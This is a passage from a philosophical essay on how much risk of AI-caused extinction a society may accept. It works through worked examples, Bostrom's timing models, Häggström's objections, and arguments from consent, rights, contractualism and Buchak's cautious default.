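A survey could measure tolerance directly by asking people what chance of catastrophe they would accept, but it couldn't simply reuse the wording of surveys that ask how likely catastrophe is. A question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers combined extinction with similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted it for an audience at Harvard. A single figure for both outcomes would hide how greatly a person's own stakes in them can differ. Ann would die in an extinction, but she might live out her life comfortably, and even get her cure, in a world that humans no longer controlled.

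A question about the risk "you would accept" is ambiguous too, because the respondent may think of their own death, of everyone's, or of what the government should allow. A survey would have to specify who faces the danger and who benefits, as in the four questions put to Ben, and also what the benefits are.

Even with careful wording, the answers would have to be very precise. Ben's exact tolerances are 6.7% when everyone would die and 9.1% when everyone except him would. If he rounds them to 5% and 10%, everyone's death appears to be 19 times as bad as success is good, and everyone else's death 9 times as bad. The difference suggests that his own death is 10 times as bad, which makes his self-regarding tolerance 9% instead of 20%. If he rounds both answers to 10%, he appears not to mind dying at all. The Harvard survey collected its answers in bands, such as 40–60%. Bands that wide would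 lose most of the information about Ben's own stake.

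## How each exclusion rule changes the acceptable level of AI risk

Suppose a regulator knows what Ann, Ben and Carl would each gain and lose, both personally and through their feelings about others. The three make up the whole society and count equally, so the regulator can add up their figures and apply the formula p* = G/(G + L). Their gains from success are all personal, so the total gain, G, is 9 + 2 + 2 = 13 under every rule, and only the total loss, L, changes.

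| What society counts | Total gain | Total loss | Joint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 23 | 36% |
| Everything except Carl's wish for machine successors | 13 | 33 | 28% |
| Only self-regarding preferences | 13 | 13 | 50% |

When all preferences count, a catastrophe costs Ann 1 and Ben 28, while Carl gains 6, so the total loss is 23. If Carl's wish for machine successors is excluded, he loses 4 instead, the total loss rises to 33, and society accepts less risk. Harsanyi's original rule excludes the wish only if it counts as antisocial. Otherwise the highest acceptable risk stays at 36%.

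The strictest rule removes both Carl's 10 units and Ben's 20. Ben's concern for others lowered the threshold more than Carl's wish raised it, so removing both raises the threshold to 50%. A regulator who adopted this rule to stop Carl from gambling with other people's lives would therefore accept a higher risk to those lives than if she had counted everything. Ng's rule gives a slightly lower threshold because it counts feelings. If Ben loses 1 unit to dread as soon as companies go ahead, the threshold is 12/26, or 46%.

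At a 20% risk, this society would go ahead under any of the rules. But most people are probably more like Ben than like Ann or Carl. Suppose instead that eight in ten people are like Ben, one is like Ann and one is like Carl. The threshold is then 11% if all preferences count, slightly lower if Carl's wish is excluded, and 28% if only self-regarding preferences count. At the AI researchers' mean estimate of 16.2%, a society with this mix would go ahead only under the strictest rule.

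Every rule still counts Ann's own stake. If society consisted only of Ben and Carl, the three thresholds would be 15%, 11% and 25%. Adding Ann at least doubles each of them.

### When exclusion makes society more cautious

Now suppose Ann does care about strangers, and AI's cures for them would be worth 20 units to her. The total gain rises to 33, so the threshold is 33/56, or 59%, if everything counts. The strictest rule drops Ann's 20 units along with Ben's and Carl's, so it still gives 50%, which this time makes society more cautious than counting everything would.

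The direction depends on whether the excluded preferences favour or oppose the gamble. More exactly, suppose they contribute g to the total gain and l to the total loss. Dropping them raises the threshold if, at the current threshold p*, they would on balance oppose going ahead:

(1 − p*)g < p*l

In the original society, the excluded preferences add nothing to the gain and 20 − 10 = 10 to the loss. They count against the gamble at any level of risk, so excluding them raises the threshold. If Ann cares about strangers, the excluded preferences add 20 to the gain and 10 to the loss. They then count in favour of the gamble at any risk below 67%. The current threshold of 59% is within that range, so excluding them lowers the threshold.

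Excluding the same concern can therefore raise or lower the level of AI risk a society accepts. For example, the benevolent gambler's concern for the sick supports the gamble at any risk below 60%. Excluding it would lower the threshold of a society that accepts risks up to 36% and raise the threshold of one that accepts risks up to 70%.

Strict exclusion would probably raise the acceptable risk, because concern only for other people's survival doesn't cancel out, and it seemed to be the more common kind of concern in the Swedish survey. However, the evidence is thin and comes from road accidents.

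### How weights change the result

Under relative utilitarianism, dropping one preference can change the weight of a person's others, because everyone's utilities are rescaled to the same range. The test assumes those weights stay the same. When all preferences count, Ben's utilities span 30 units, Ann's 10 and Carl's 6, so rescaling shrinks Ben's fears far more than Carl's hopes.

| What society counts | Equal weights | Everyone rescaled to the same range |
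|---|---|---|
| Everything | 36% | 97.5% |
| Everything except Carl's wish | 28% | 43% |
| Only self-regarding preferences | 50% | 48% |

After rescaling, Carl's wish almost exactly cancels Ann's and Ben's losses, so society would accept nearly any risk. Exclusion now makes society much more cautious, although nobody's preferences have changed.

A referendum does not measure the strength of preferences. Ann and Carl would outvote Ben at any risk below 90%. If all three considered only the effects on themselves, the majority would accept a risk of at most 33%, because Carl would then vote against anything higher.

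### Bostrom's count of years

The three-person society is invented, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar calculation for everyone now alive. He is best known for arguing that preventing human extinction should be a global priority, mainly because so many people could live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people, and asks when they should want superintelligence to arrive.

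His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

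(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 97%. In the threshold formula, the loss is 40 years and the gain is 1,360, and 1,360/1,400 is 97%. Jones's threshold for a one-off risk has the same form, but he considered only a halving of mortality, whereas Bostrom assumes that it falls 35-fold.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. If life after AI were also twice as good, this threshold would rise to 67% and the earlier one to 98.6%.

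This is close to a self-regarding count, because each person's stake is their own future life, but Mori's sovereignty would also require using each person's own attitude to risk. By treating every year as equally valuable, Bostrom's first model implies that success is worth 34 times as much to people as their remaining lives. By Ben's own account, it is worth only a quarter as much to him as his life. If he expected 1,400 years from success, his valuation would mean that the extra centuries matter much less to him than the next few decades.

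In replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he means the first model to show only that developing superintelligence would increase life expectancy at risks up to 97%, contrary to what some critics of AI have claimed. He does not mean it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also advised readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers.

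### How waiting lowers the acceptable risk

A society can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next models, about one person in forty dies each year before the launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls at a steady rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. His equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

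p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + ρ)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards (1/1,400), r is the rate at which the risk falls, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate for later years of life. If r and ρ are both zero, the formula gives the original 97%.

With a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk drops to 44%, because most of the extra centuries are so distant that they hardly count. Without discounting, but with the risk falling by 10% a year, the acceptable risk drops to 19%. With both, it is 15%. So the chance to make AI safer lowers the acceptable risk more than discounting does. The starting risk affects only how long society must wait to reach the acceptable level.

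Bostrom then also assumes that life after AI is twice as good, which favours an earlier launch, and that additional years are worth less to people who already expect many, which favours a later one. The table uses a 3% discount rate and shows how long people should wait with these changes and what risk they would then accept.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
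|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now at 20% | Launch now at 50% | Never launch |
| 10% | 1.1 years, then 18% | 8.4 years, then 21% | 12.5 years, then 21% |
| 50% | 2.3 years, then 4% | 3.6 years, then 4% | 4.2 years, then 4% |
| 90% | 1.2 years, then 1% | 1.6 years, then 1% | 1.8 years, then 1% |

The risks in the lower rows are far below 97%, so treating 97% as Bostrom's result would be misleading. But those lower risks depend on safety research making steady progress. Without any progress, people in this model should accept a 50% chance of extinction today.

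The results may also understate people's caution. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He assumes only mild risk aversion, with a coefficient of 0.26 based on research in health economics. Without discounting, someone with that level of risk aversion would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan, which many people would probably also refuse.

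In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up for a while once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study it directly. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year until developers have the system, five years from now. Bostrom calculates that they should then pause for 1.3 years before releasing it. By the end of the pause, the risk would be about 15%. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

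Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. If society gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, the acceptable risk rises further. For example, if Ann counts double because she is old and ill, the self-regarding threshold in her society rises from 50% to 61%.

### Concern for children and parents

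Bostrom considers people's concern for others. An old woman might want superintelligence soon for her own sake but prefer a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose. Her grandchildren might be happy to wait but want an earlier launch for her sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns might come to "roughly a wash", because we love our parents and grandparents as well as our children and grandchildren. If so, leaving them out makes little difference to the acceptable level of risk.

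Counting people's concern for others leaves the threshold unchanged only if they care about the older and younger generations equally. In the Swedish survey, respondents valued their child's safety several times as highly as a relative's or friend's. Suppose a society consists of an elderly mother with Ann's stakes and an adult son with Ben's stakes for himself. If only their own gains and losses count, the threshold is 55%, and it would stay there if they cared about each other equally. But if, roughly in line with the survey, she counts his gains and losses at 2.5 times her own and he counts hers at 0.4 times his own, the total gain is 19.6 and the total loss is 29.4, so the threshold falls to 40%.

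The survey's figure for children might not apply to adult sons, so the effect could be smaller. But for the effects to cancel out, the mother must also care about her son's gains as much as his losses. If she mainly wants him to stay alive, as Ben wants for his daughter, the threshold falls even further. Bostrom's "wash" therefore seems too optimistic, and counting concern for relatives would probably lower the acceptable risk.

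### People who would refuse the deal

Many people would turn down a longer life at anything like these odds. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly counts well-being instead of what people prefer. Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd and give no figure.

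This is only a guess, and refusing to answer isn't the same as having a tolerance of zero. But Häggström's objection is a serious one. Someone could reply that these people are confused, and that their true preferences match Bostrom's calculation. Häggström calls this paternalism, and says he could not support a version that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone. (Bostrom's first timing model does favour an immediate launch at 95%, but only without discounting or safety progress.)

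Some of the forum's readers doubted that most people want much longer lives. One pointed out that societies give extreme longevity no priority and often regard the wish for it as selfish. A person who wants only the 40 years she already expects gains nothing from a longer life, so the highest AI risk she would accept is zero. If AI would make those 40 years twice as good, she would accept a risk of up to 50%.

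Bostrom considers a related view, that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy. He suspects people find this plausible because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients valued their time.

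The study is good evidence against assuming that old people have little to live for, but if they have more to live for, they also have more to lose in a catastrophe. An observer who puts Ann's loss at 1 unit may be making the same mistake as those decision-makers. If her loss is 5 units, her own tolerance falls from 90% to 64%, and the self-regarding threshold for her society falls from 50% to 43%.

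Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. If so, his first model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everybody would find the second option horrible. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the 97% chance of killing everyone worse, because the other option leaves survivors who could have descendants.

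Bostrom repeated that he was not endorsing the 97%. He also said there may be reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technology to progress, and that killing some people while sparing others produces very unequal outcomes. Those are good reasons to find the second deal especially repugnant, but they don't make the first acceptable. The first deal could be fairer and still be worse, because it would probably end humanity.

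### People not yet born

Häggström cares about future generations and complains that Bostrom's analysis leaves them out. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving them for later work. Häggström considers this a way to disown the conclusions if anyone objects, and thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to publish first. Bostrom replied to similar criticism on the forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be one part of a more complex view and is therefore worth examining separately.

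People not yet born have no self-regarding preferences, so the strictest exclusion rule leaves them out unless society adds a separate moral rule that gives their lives weight. Leaving them out has a large effect on the acceptable level of risk.

One critic on the forum imagined that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. He was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. A regulator who considered only self-regarding preferences could count people's disappointment at not having children, but not their belief that the end of humanity would be terrible. If AI caused infertility but also made lives much longer and happier, she might well approve the AI.

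Another reader estimated how much concern for the future would change the results of Bostrom's first timing model. He supposed that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months, launch at a risk of about 19%, and could expect to live 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, launch at a risk of about 6%, and could expect to live 1,008 years. He called his method crude, but he had checked his code by reproducing Bostrom's table, in which he found a misprint.

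The 10% is an assumption, and readers disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. One thought they care little, and pointed to falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The critic who raised the infertility case replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom thought governments come closer to serving current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. All of this is compatible with people caring somewhat about the future, and giving up 10% of a 1,100-year life would still leave them far better off than they are now.

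A separate moral rule would give future people a weight that doesn't depend on how much living people care about them. Suppose society added ten future people to the self-regarding count for Ann, Ben and Carl. Each would gain 2 units if AI succeeds, and society counts never existing as a loss of 8 for each of them. The total gain is then 33 and the total loss 93, so the threshold falls from 50% to 26%. As more future people are added, the threshold approaches but never falls below 20%, which is their own tolerance.

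Counting a vast future population would therefore not rule out every gamble if society had to launch now or never. It matters much more when society can wait. Suppose the risk is 20% today and would fall to about 2% over 20 years. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, about four in ten of the people now alive would die during the delay. For people who would live centuries from now, the delay does very little harm and greatly improves the chance that anyone will be alive then. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective, which includes all possible future generations, if they reduce the risk of extinction.

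Many philosophers would reject this rule because they don't believe never existing can be a loss to anyone. A regulator who accepts the rule should be careful about also counting living people's concern for future generations, since by Ng's argument that would count the same lives twice.

A regulator who gives weight to possible people must decide which possible beings count. Carl could argue that if a person born in 2200 counts, so does a conscious machine built in 2200. Bostrom sets aside digital minds with moral status, among other questions, as too exotic for the paper. If such machines counted and had good lives, a catastrophe that left them in charge would be a smaller loss, so the acceptable risk could rise again even though society had excluded Carl's wish.

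## Consent, rights and caution when choosing risks for others

Because Ann is indifferent to other people, no exclusion rule lowers her 90% risk tolerance. But if society ran a 90% risk of extinction for her sake, Ben would have a serious complaint. He could be objecting to what she wants, or to a danger he never agreed to face.

We can test this by changing one thing at a time. Suppose Ann comes to care about Ben and would be sorry if he died, but still wants her cure enough to accept the same risk. Ben faces the same danger, and his complaint is hardly weaker. If she stays indifferent but Ben studies the odds and agrees to the gamble, he has little to complain about. He also can't complain if Ann takes an experimental drug with a 90% chance of killing only her. His complaint seems to be mainly about consent.

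Motives still matter to some extent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares throwing a brick down on someone from a high building with throwing one down without checking whether anybody is below. The moral difference isn't just in how likely the brick is to hit someone. The embittered neighbour is like the first thrower and Ann is like the second, but both throwers endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

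### Rights against risk

If the complaint is about consent, perhaps Ben has a right not to be endangered by others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. The strictest answer is that any chance is. Ben's right not to be killed would then include a right that nobody do anything that makes his death more likely, so nobody could drive in his town without his permission.

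Judith Jarvis Thomson also discusses risk in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), which Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites alongside Nozick's book. She distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. A driver who swerves across a stranger's lawn to avoid a child infringes the owner's right but doesn't violate it, because he has a good enough reason. Similarly, people could have a right against every risk, but others would often be permitted to infringe that right. We would then need to know what counts as a good enough reason.

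One proposal is to allow risks below some threshold, such as one in a million. Nozick objected that stealing a pin violates the owner's rights even though the loss is tiny, so it is unclear why imposing a tiny chance of a great harm wouldn't violate rights too. Häggström also pointed out that limiting the risk of each AI release doesn't limit the total risk.

These objections make it hard to say which small risks are permissible, but we don't need an exact threshold to judge a large one. We wouldn't let a driver make a journey with a 5% chance of killing a pedestrian, and 5% was the AI researchers' median estimate of the danger from AI. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion could still compare AI development to ordinary driving, but the dispute would then be about whose estimate to use.

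In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines opening a revolver, checking it carefully and saying he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no, because he needs stronger evidence when more is at stake. By the same reasoning, a person needn't accept a company's word that its AI system is safe, even if that evidence would satisfy them on a less important question.

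### Compensation and fair exchange

People may also be entitled to impose a risk if they compensate whoever it harms. If a factory's fumes make its neighbours ill, the owner can pay for their treatment and lost wages. Compensation can't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay or receive it.

A company could instead pay people in advance. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, so paying everyone in the United States that much would cost about $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Ben would also have to be free to turn the money down, and if the company went ahead after he refused, he still wouldn't have consented.

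Hansson himself proposes a fair exchange of risks. He begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override this right. On his view, it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, Ben lets other people drive near him, and in return they let him drive near them. People can also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit.

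AI development fits this model poorly. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. Most motorists have all three roles. Ben would bear the risk of AI and might benefit from it, but he doesn't decide on it. The head of an AI company decides and stands to gain far more than Ben if all goes well. Ben also imposes no risk of comparable size on anyone else.

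At a 15% risk, the gamble is bad for Ben if his fear for his daughter counts as part of his own interest, and good for him if it doesn't.

### Justifying a risk to each person

*What we together risk* (2021) begins with two friends climbing a mountain on Skye, who must decide together whether to continue when mist and heavy rain set in. They can talk it over, and if one wants to turn back, both can. If eight billion people each had that veto, almost no decision would be possible. Hansson makes this point about driving, where requiring everyone's actual agreement would produce "a society of stalemates".

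Contractualists try to keep the idea behind consent without giving everyone a veto. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible if we can justify it to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. We compare one person's objection with another's, so many small objections don't add up to outweigh a large one.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies this idea to risk using the example of a virus that threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. A third would fully protect 999,000 children and certainly fail for 1,000 whom doctors can already identify. About the same number of children would die with the second vaccine as with the third, but Frick thinks only the second is justifiable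 to each child. Beforehand, every child has good reason to accept the second vaccine's tiny risk of death to avoid certain paralysis, whereas the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine can't help have no such reason to accept it.

This approach is called *ex ante* contractualism, because it judges each person's objection by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. It seems well suited to AI, since nobody can say in advance who will benefit. But Ben and Ann have very different prospects. At a 30% risk, considering only himself, Ben expects to lose 1 unit if society goes ahead, while Ann expects to miss out on 6 if it doesn't. Ann's objection is the larger one at any risk below 55%.

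Adding more people like Ben would not change this result, because this method compares single objections instead of adding them together. With a thousand Bens and one Ann, it would still allow a risk of up to 55%, while a weighted sum would put the joint threshold at about 20%. A method meant to protect individuals would thus let one dying woman's interests justify a very large risk to a thousand healthy people. A contractualist could reply that Ben objects both to his expected loss and to others gambling with his life without his agreement. That seems right, but it brings back the question of when a right against risk may be overridden.

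Contractualists could instead judge objections by what actually happens (the *ex post* approach). *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma. If people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policies become hard to justify, since almost every policy that creates some risk will eventually kill somebody. But if only expected outcomes matter, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes weighing both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

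*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* approach also can't explain why victims of everyday risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. Suppose a road accident leaves someone paralysed. If the benefits of driving already justified the risk to her, it is hard to see why anyone owes her anything now.

### A cautious default

The philosopher Lara Buchak asks what attitude to risk we should adopt when we choose for someone else. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would slightly ease a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. He might reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but Buchak thinks that if we don't know his attitude to risk, we should choose ice for him.

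Her principle, which Mogensen (2024) quotes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, is to assume that a person has the most cautious attitude "within reason" unless we know his actual attitude, in which case we should use that. Learning that most people would take the risk is not enough. If you were buying him ice cream, you would have a reason to choose chocolate if most people prefer it. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a gamble, you can't impose it on him because the majority would accept.

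The principle also makes Ann's indifference relevant only to the risk she runs herself, not to the risk that society may impose on Ben or a stranger. Batteux and colleagues found that people don't generally follow such a principle, though they were somewhat more cautious for others in medical decisions. This finding doesn't refute Buchak, because she is describing how people ought to choose.

Her theory separates how much the outcomes matter to a person from how heavily that person weighs the worse ones. A function r replaces the probability of success with a decision weight. If success brings G and catastrophe costs L, the person accepts a probability p of catastrophe when

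r(1 − p) × G > [1 − r(1 − p)] × L

When r(1 − p) = 1 − p, this is the ordinary condition for accepting a gamble. A cautious person gives success less weight than its probability. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half, though this is close to the limit. For someone this cautious, r(0.5) is 1/6, and they would accept a coin flip only if the possible gain were more than five times the possible loss.

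That gives only one point on the curve. If we assume that r raises the probability of success to a fixed power, the power must be about 2.6. If success would add a quarter as much to a stranger's life as catastrophe would take away, we would accept a risk of up to 20% on his behalf without special caution, but only about 8% with Buchak's default. For a stranger with Ann's stakes, the limit falls from 90% to 59%, so even a very cautious person with so little to lose should accept a large risk for a cure.

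Buchak also uses the cautious default to work out how society should distribute benefits. Like Harsanyi, she asks what people would choose if they didn't know which member of society they would be. Here she leaves out their concern for one another, for much the same reason that Dworkin excluded external preferences. Her approach would therefore replace Ann's recklessness with caution, but it might still exclude Ben's fear for his daughter.

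### When caution is for future people

We can't know the risk attitudes of people who don't exist yet, so Buchak thinks we should be very cautious when making decisions that mainly affect them. This seems to favour slowing down AI, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has applied a refined version of her principle to humanity's survival, which is a gamble because the future could be wonderful or terrible. In his simplified model, someone who wants to maximise total welfare but gives enough weight to the worst futures should prefer voluntary human extinction. Pettigrew treats this mainly as a reason to doubt the kind of reasoning that leads to it.

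Mogensen argues that respect for people's risk attitudes doesn't support that conclusion. Such respect requires us to judge each person's prospects as that person would. But someone who will exist only if humanity survives has no level of welfare in the futures where it doesn't, so her prospects are undefined. Mogensen suggests that we may need a separate, impersonal reason to care about such people. If so, a cautious default can help protect Ben, but we can't use it to judge how bad it would be if his descendants never existed.

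### Blessenohl's dilemma

Even for people who already exist, respecting different attitudes to risk can have strange results. In *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), the philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued that we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone dislikes or one that is certain to turn out worse. In an example with two patients, Lena is cautious and Kofi is bold, and a coin flip will determine how many extra years of life they get from each of two treatment plans.

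| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lena 5, Kofi 10 | Lena 5, Kofi 0 |
| Second | Lena 11, Kofi 6 | Lena 1, Kofi 6 |

Lena prefers a certain 5 years to an even chance of 11 or 1, and Kofi prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 6. Both therefore prefer the first plan, so by the Pareto condition society should choose it.

But the second plan turns out better whichever way the coin lands. On heads, the two patients get 11 and 6 years instead of 10 and 5. On tails, they get 6 and 1 instead of 5 and 0. An impartial judge who doesn't mind which patient gets which amount must prefer the second plan, and so violate the Pareto condition.

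Mogensen considers a similar case and thinks that anyone who wants to respect people's risk attitudes should choose what both people prefer. We could hardly justify the second plan to Lena by its higher total when neither she nor Kofi wants it. But choosing what they both prefer means giving up the idea that we should choose only by how good the outcomes are. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) concludes that if society respects the unanimous choices of well-informed, rational people, then, given some plausible assumptions, the value of an outcome can't depend only on how well off everyone is.

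Buchak's method has a similar problem. According to *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), the method recommends some choices that everyone would rationally reject and others that guarantee a worse distribution.

The dilemma probably matters less for extinction than for decisions about who gets which treatment. Lena and Kofi's case depends on their doing well or badly at different times. If everyone gains from success and loses from catastrophe, going ahead is better if it succeeds and worse if it ends in catastrophe, so neither choice is certain to turn out worse. People can still disagree about whether to go ahead, but they don't face Blessenohl's dilemma.

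### Russian roulette and risky surgery

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often warns about the dangers of AI, said in February 2026 that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing, close to the AI researchers' mean estimate of 16.2%.

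Russell's comparison suggests that consent is missing, though he didn't mention it in that remark. People who play Russian roulette normally risk their own lives, but the companies are risking everyone else's. He also thinks the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop but can't do so alone. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, explains that competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If that is right, the company heads have less choice than the comparison implies, which is a reason for governments to act.

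Bostrom rejects the comparison and likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous bypass operation. The surgery might kill him at once, but without it he will probably die within months. He can wait for a better surgeon, as society can wait for safer AI, but he might die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

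| | Roulette played on others | Heart surgery | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The person with the gun | The patient | Mainly companies and governments |
| Who could benefit | At most the person with the gun | The patient | Many people, though unequally |
| Cost of waiting | None | A growing chance of death | Deaths that AI might have prevented |
| Who can refuse | None of the targets | The patient | Nobody on their own |

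The roulette comparison leaves out the harm of waiting, since a person who isn't shot goes on with life. In the surgery comparison, one patient bears the risk, gets the benefit and makes the decision, so it leaves out the problem of consent. Bostrom's calculations of life expectancy can show that an operation would be worth the risk, but a surgeon still may not operate on a competent adult who has refused.

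A third case combines the two problems. Suppose a doctor has a gas with an 80% chance of curing everybody in a hospital and a 20% chance of killing them all. If everyone inside were dying and had agreed, she may release it. But the hospital also contains visitors, nurses and a boy with a broken arm. Most people would say she may not release the gas without asking them, even if it would increase the average life expectancy in the building. They would probably also say she should urgently look for a way to treat only the dying patients.

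With AI, there may be no way to treat only the dying patients, at least for the most ambitious benefits. Bostrom could also say that everyone is mortal, so nobody is like the boy with the broken arm. That is true over a century, but the boy, unlike a dying patient, can wait decades for a safer treatment.

### The people a halt would leave without a cure

If society refuses the gamble and halts AI, Ann will die of an illness that AI might have cured. She could say that society is gambling with her life too, and that she never consented to the halt, just as Ben never consented to the gamble.

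An example in Hansson's 2004 paper shows why such victims are easy to overlook. Suppose 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. About fifteen will fall ill, but about ten of them would have anyway, so nobody can tell which five the chemical harmed. Similarly, after a halt nobody could say which deaths AI would have prevented. Hansson observes that societies spend much more on saving identified people than on preventing deaths among people they can't identify, and that this is hard to defend when the suffering is the same.

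Even so, failing to cure Ann seems different from endangering Ben. Her disease threatens her life whether or not Ben exists, whereas the danger to him comes from a machine that other people choose to build. She has a claim to help, but people usually can't claim help that puts others in mortal danger against their will. If Ann needed a transplant, she couldn't demand an operation with a 20% chance of killing a bystander.

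A legal halt is more than a failure to help, because governments would be stopping companies and patients who want to go ahead. Suppose a police officer holds back somebody who is throwing a rope to a drowning woman. That would normally be terrible, perhaps as bad as drowning her. But if the rope had a 20% chance of dragging other people into the water, the officer would have a good reason to step in. A halt therefore needs a strong justification, such as a large risk to unwilling people, and a one-in-a-billion risk isn't enough.

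Society could allow for this difference by giving extra weight to losses it imposes on people who have refused. If only each person's own gains and losses count, the joint threshold for Ann, Ben and Carl is 50%. Ben refuses any risk above 7%, while the other two accept. If his possible loss counts five times as much because he has refused, the threshold falls to 22%, and if it counts ten times as much, to 13%. With a weight above about 22, the threshold stays at 7%, because Ben would agree to any lower risk. In the society where eight in ten people are like Ben, a weight of five lowers the threshold from 28% to 8%.

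Ben's love for his daughter affects this calculation even though her welfare isn't added to his. That love is why he refuses at 10%, and people can refuse a risk for any reason. A patient may turn down an operation because his daughter needs him, and the doctor doesn't ask what he would have decided without her. Ann's and Carl's agreement, however, counts only as permission to risk their own lives.

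The arguments in these cases don't determine the weight. An infinite weight would let one person who refused every risk block AI forever, however many patients died, while a weight of one would mean that Ben's refusal made no difference.

Nozick's discussion of risk also suggests that society would owe Ann compensation. He argued that if a community forbids an epileptic to drive because he might hurt someone, it should compensate him for the disadvantage. Ann isn't building the technology, but halting it to protect others would still deprive her of a possible cure. Unlike the victims of an extinction, she would be alive to receive compensation, such as better care and faster medical research that doesn't depend on dangerous AI. But if the research came too late, no compensation would make up for the years she lost.
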